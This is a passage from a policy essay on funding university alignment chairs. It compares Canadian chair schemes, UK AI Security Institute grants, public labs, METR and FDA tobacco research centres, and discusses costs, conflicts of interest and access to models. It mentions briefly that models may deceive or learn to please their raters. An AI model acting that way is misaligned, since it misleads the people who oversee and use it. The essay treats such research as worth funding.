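| Goldenberg chair | 19 months | 37 months | About 1,200 times |
| Alignment Project grant | About 7 months | 19 months | About 40 times |

The last column is not a forecast. A 1,200-fold increase on 27 hours is about 16 years of full-time work, and the trend may well break before it gets that far. But even if progress slowed a great deal, a proposal to test a particular kind of system would be out of date by the time the holder of an Excellence Chair started work.

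Grants can be late too. The UK AI Security Institute planned to tell applicants its decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025. The government announced the winners on 20 February 2026, though applicants may have heard earlier.

Results about a single model go out of date fastest. A finding that a particular chatbot helps with hacking is useful until the company replaces the chatbot. Test questions and published attacks expire similarly, while testing software lasts longer if someone maintains it.

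Work on what counts as evidence should stay useful for years, because the statistical limits on what a run of faultless answers can prove apply to any model, however capable. Theory about why training produces models that please their raters should also last, as should agreed rules about what a company may cut from an outsider's report. Methods for finding deception in a model's internal signals are less certain to last, because a future model may work differently inside.

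For now, models are also worse than people at the judgement this work needs. When METR had models design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what to test is therefore still a good use of a professor's time, though writing the code for the test is becoming a poor one. People may not keep this advantage for eight years, which is a reason to fund a person with a broad question and leave them free to change the plan.

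### Terms for an alignment chair

The university should pay the professor's salary, and the award should pay for research. Universities now spend only about a fifth of a Canada Research Chair award on research, and setting aside a separate sum for research does not fully solve the problem. SSHRC's *Evaluation of the Canada Research Chairs Program (CRCP)* (2023) found that some new Tier 2 chairholders did not know about their yearly C$20,000 for research. The evaluators thought that universities might have folded it into a general support package. A funder could avoid this by telling the professor the exact sum in writing. The Goldenberg rules already encourage universities to pay their chairholders themselves and to count this as their contribution. Poorer universities would find that hard, so the state might have to cover the salary through a separate grant.

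The research money should also rise with costs, because the Canada Research Chairs lost about a third of their value while the award stayed the same for 22 years. Consumer prices are a reasonable guide for wages but a bad one for compute, because the price of a processor-hour and the number of hours needed both change quickly. It would be safer to promise a yearly number of hours on processors able to run the largest open-weight models. Buying machines at the start is riskier. Goldenberg chairs must request their equipment within three months of accepting the award, before the professor has a team, and processors bought that early would be old by the middle of the term.

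Germany guarantees the professor a tenured post after the award ends, but a testing group also needs its engineers. An alignment chair should come with permanent posts for two engineers and about two years of declining payments afterwards, like those HHMI gave scientists it stopped supporting. Universities would have to sign these commitments before the award starts. SSHRC found that some chairholders never received the support they had been promised, so the funder could hold back part of the money until the contracts are in place.

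Employing two engineers indefinitely would be the most expensive condition for the university, at about C$400,000 a year. Many universities would refuse it unless the state paid part of the cost.

Three chairs in one place could share one team of engineers. Each would then need about C$400,000 a year for the team instead of C$1.2 million, and the work would continue if one professor left for a company. German clusters work in a similar way on a larger scale. The Goldenberg scheme's junior post is also meant to keep the work going, since a junior colleague is the most likely person to carry it on. The university must put the recruit on the tenure track and can win a further six years of support.

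Chairholders should publicly disclose their company jobs, shares, grants, donated compute and periods of leave at a lab over the past five years. Evidence from social media research suggests that voluntary disclosure in journals misses more than half of such ties. Chairholders who publish verdicts on frontier labs should also give up paid posts at those labs and shares in them while they hold the chair. Former lab employees should remain eligible, because they know where to look for problems.

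Renewal conditions should not undo this by rewarding partnerships with companies, as the Goldenberg extension can. Reviewers could instead ask whether other people use the professor's tests, and whether the claims the professor has checked include some that turned out to be true and some that turned out to be false.

Access is the hardest term to guarantee, because the funder doesn't own the models. But it has more bargaining power than a single professor and could negotiate one agreement for all its chairholders. The agreement should give them enough time with each model, specify which categories of information a company may remove, and leave them free to publish everything else. A funder could start from AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. METR's staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The funder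 could also place chairholders for part of the year at a government institute such as the UK AI Security Institute, which says it has priority access to leading models.

If no company would sign, the funder should say openly that the chairs are for theory and open-weight models. The chairs would still be useful, but nobody should present them as a check on the labs.

Ten chairs with a full team each would cost about C$12 million a year, or C$96 million over eight years, excluding the professors' salaries. That is less than two-thirds of what Canada promised LawZero. If every three or four chairs shared a team, the cost would fall by well over half.

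### Professors for a regulator

The United States has paid for academic expertise on an industry that it regulates. After Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco products in 2009, the agency needed to know, for example, how flavours affect young people's smoking and how toxic new products are. In 2013 the FDA and the National Institutes of Health set up 14 Tobacco Centers of Regulatory Science, mostly at universities, with up to US$273 million over five years. That is an average of up to about US$3.9 million a year for each centre, enough to fund more than four of the testing teams described above.

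The FDA sets the research priorities, and the National Institutes of Health runs the scientific review and administers the grants. Tobacco companies fund the work through fees required by law. They have no say in which centres win, so they have much less influence than they would through a grant or a gift. Frontier labs could pay for alignment chairs through a similar fee, set by law and spent by a research council. This would give them less influence than they have in AISI's alignment fund, which they help finance voluntarily.

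The centres had a customer from the beginning, which the Excellence Chairs mostly lacked. An AI regulator that published its open questions every year would be a customer for alignment professors, but it might not ask whether its own rules work.

The arrangement did not make the centres permanent. A second round in 2018 funded nine, not all of them from the first round. Industry fees also did not protect the regulator from politics. In April 2025 the Trump administration removed the head of the FDA's tobacco centre and cut its staff, even though the fees, not general taxes, paid for them.

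The precedent shows that a state can make an industry pay for university research without letting it choose the projects. It is harder to tell whether the research led to better regulation. That would require tracing which FDA rules and product decisions relied on the centres' findings and judging whether the agency would have decided differently without them.

### When to use something else

| Instrument | How long it lasts | How fast it can act | Who could influence it | What it can see |
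|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment chair on the terms above | 8 years, then a permanent post | Two to four years to a first result | The government, at renewal | Open-weight models, and closed ones if the funder has an agreement |
| Project grant | Often one or two years | Under a year to start | The funders, sometimes including labs | Public products, often with free credits |
| Public research lab | Up to 6 years for the Oxford and UCL labs | Slow to build, quick afterwards | The research council and industry partners | Everything about its own models, little about others |
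| Government institute | As long as ministers pay | Weeks, once it has staff | Ministers, and labs that grant access | Leading models, sometimes before release |
| Non-profit evaluator | As long as donors pay | Weeks, once it has staff | Donors, and labs that grant access | Internal data, with limits on what it may publish |

Project grants are the best way to find out who is interested, and they start quickly. The UK AI Security Institute says its earlier Challenge Fund aimed to decide within four weeks of a full application. The weakness of project grants is that they end. A government could use them as the first stage of a chair programme and offer chairs to people who were still publishing on alignment a year after their grant ran out.

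UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, will give new public labs at Oxford and UCL up to a combined £60 million over six years, plus access to computing worth tens of millions. The government had first planned one lab with £40 million, so each will get less than the single lab would have. Even so, each could get up to £5 million a year, about eight times the cost of the testing team.

Each lab gets about £8 million at first, and UKRI planned to release the rest of the funding after an assessment in autumn 2026. This limits the loss to taxpayers if a lab starts badly, but a professor considering a move to one of the labs in June could count on only about a quarter of the total.

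UCL's lab will look for new designs for open-source models that run on ordinary hardware, and Oxford's will look for ways to train AI without huge data centres. Both will help researchers found companies, and neither is for alignment. They could still help alignment professors indirectly, because a public lab that trains its own models can give outsiders the training data and internal records that frontier labs keep private. An alignment lab set up the same way would suit research that needs engineers and a lot of compute, but it would tell the public little about whether a particular company's claims are true.

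A government institute such as Britain's AISI can start work on a new model sooner than a chair programme, because it already has staff and doesn't first have to hold a competition. But it works for ministers, who also want AI companies to invest in Britain. Ministers can redirect an institute far more easily than a tenured professor. In 2025, for example, the government changed AISI's name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and put more weight on security.

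METR published its assessment less than three months after starting work at Anthropic, and it saw internal data that no professor has seen. A non-profit can also pay more than a university and set its own questions. But METR helps AI companies develop their safety policies and also assesses how they manage the risks those policies cover. Both jobs are useful, though its assessments would be easier to trust if a different organisation helped with the policies.

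A country that has neither an institute nor a non-profit evaluator should probably build one before it pays for chairs, because the chairs would depend on it for access. Once it has one, chairs add something the others lack, because a tenured professor can say that the institute is wrong, work on a question for ten years and train the people the institute will want to hire.

### Speed, candidates and the pull of the labs

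The strongest objection to chairs is that they are too slow. The early Excellence Chairs were, but much of the delay came from the selection process, and Canada has roughly halved the length of that process for the Goldenberg chairs. There is probably a limit to how fast a scheme can recruit from abroad. When the Canada 150 chairs held a quick competition over one summer, some candidates declined because they could not decide in time whether to move their work and families, according to SSHRC/NSERC. The slower Excellence Chairs lost candidates who took other jobs while they waited. A programme that needs to start quickly could appoint people who already live in the country, and give them compute and engineers first.

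It is less clear whether there are enough good candidates. General competitions do not attract many. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada Impact+ Research Chairs and Canada Impact+ Emerging Leaders* (2026), only 16 per cent of applications for what became the Goldenberg chairs were mainly about advanced digital technologies, which include quantum computing and cybersecurity as well as AI, compared with 37 per cent for health.

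AISI's competition, which was for alignment alone, did much better. It drew hundreds of applications, funded 60 teams and shortlisted another 41. Applying for a grant is much easier than moving to another country for a chair, and some of the 101 teams were at companies or non-profits. Still, the pool would be reasonable for a programme that wanted ten professors, though one that wanted a hundred would probably have to lower its standards. In South Africa, chairholders with weak records did worse than similar researchers without chairs.

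The rule on company ties would shrink the pool further, especially among senior people. A funder could compensate by appointing younger researchers, as long as it judged them on their best work instead of the length of their record. It could also look outside universities. Goldenberg nominees may come from elsewhere if they are qualified to be professors, which would let a university hire someone from AISI, METR or a lab.

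The remaining worry is that the state would pay to train staff for the companies it wants to check. The Excellence Chairs' record is somewhat reassuring. Of 129 former team members with jobs, 49 per cent worked at universities, 29 per cent in the private sector and 14 per cent in government, according to SSHRC/NSERC. But most of those chairs were in fields such as health and the environment, where companies compete less for new PhDs. In AI, about 71 per cent of new PhDs in North America go to industry.

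If that pattern held, a chair with two doctoral students at a time would produce about four PhDs in eight years, and three of them would join companies. Some might make the labs' models safer from inside, which would be a good use of public money, but they could no longer check the labs from outside. A rule against graduates joining a lab would be hard to enforce and would deter the best students.

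A chair programme would work better if it gave the people it trains an alternative to company jobs. Ten chairs would train about 40 people in eight years, of whom about 28 would leave for companies. If each chair also came with two permanent engineering posts, there would be 20 jobs in the same groups for people who would rather stay. Universities could not match what companies pay, but they could offer jobs that don't end with the next grant, which most postdoctoral researchers in the field can't expect now.
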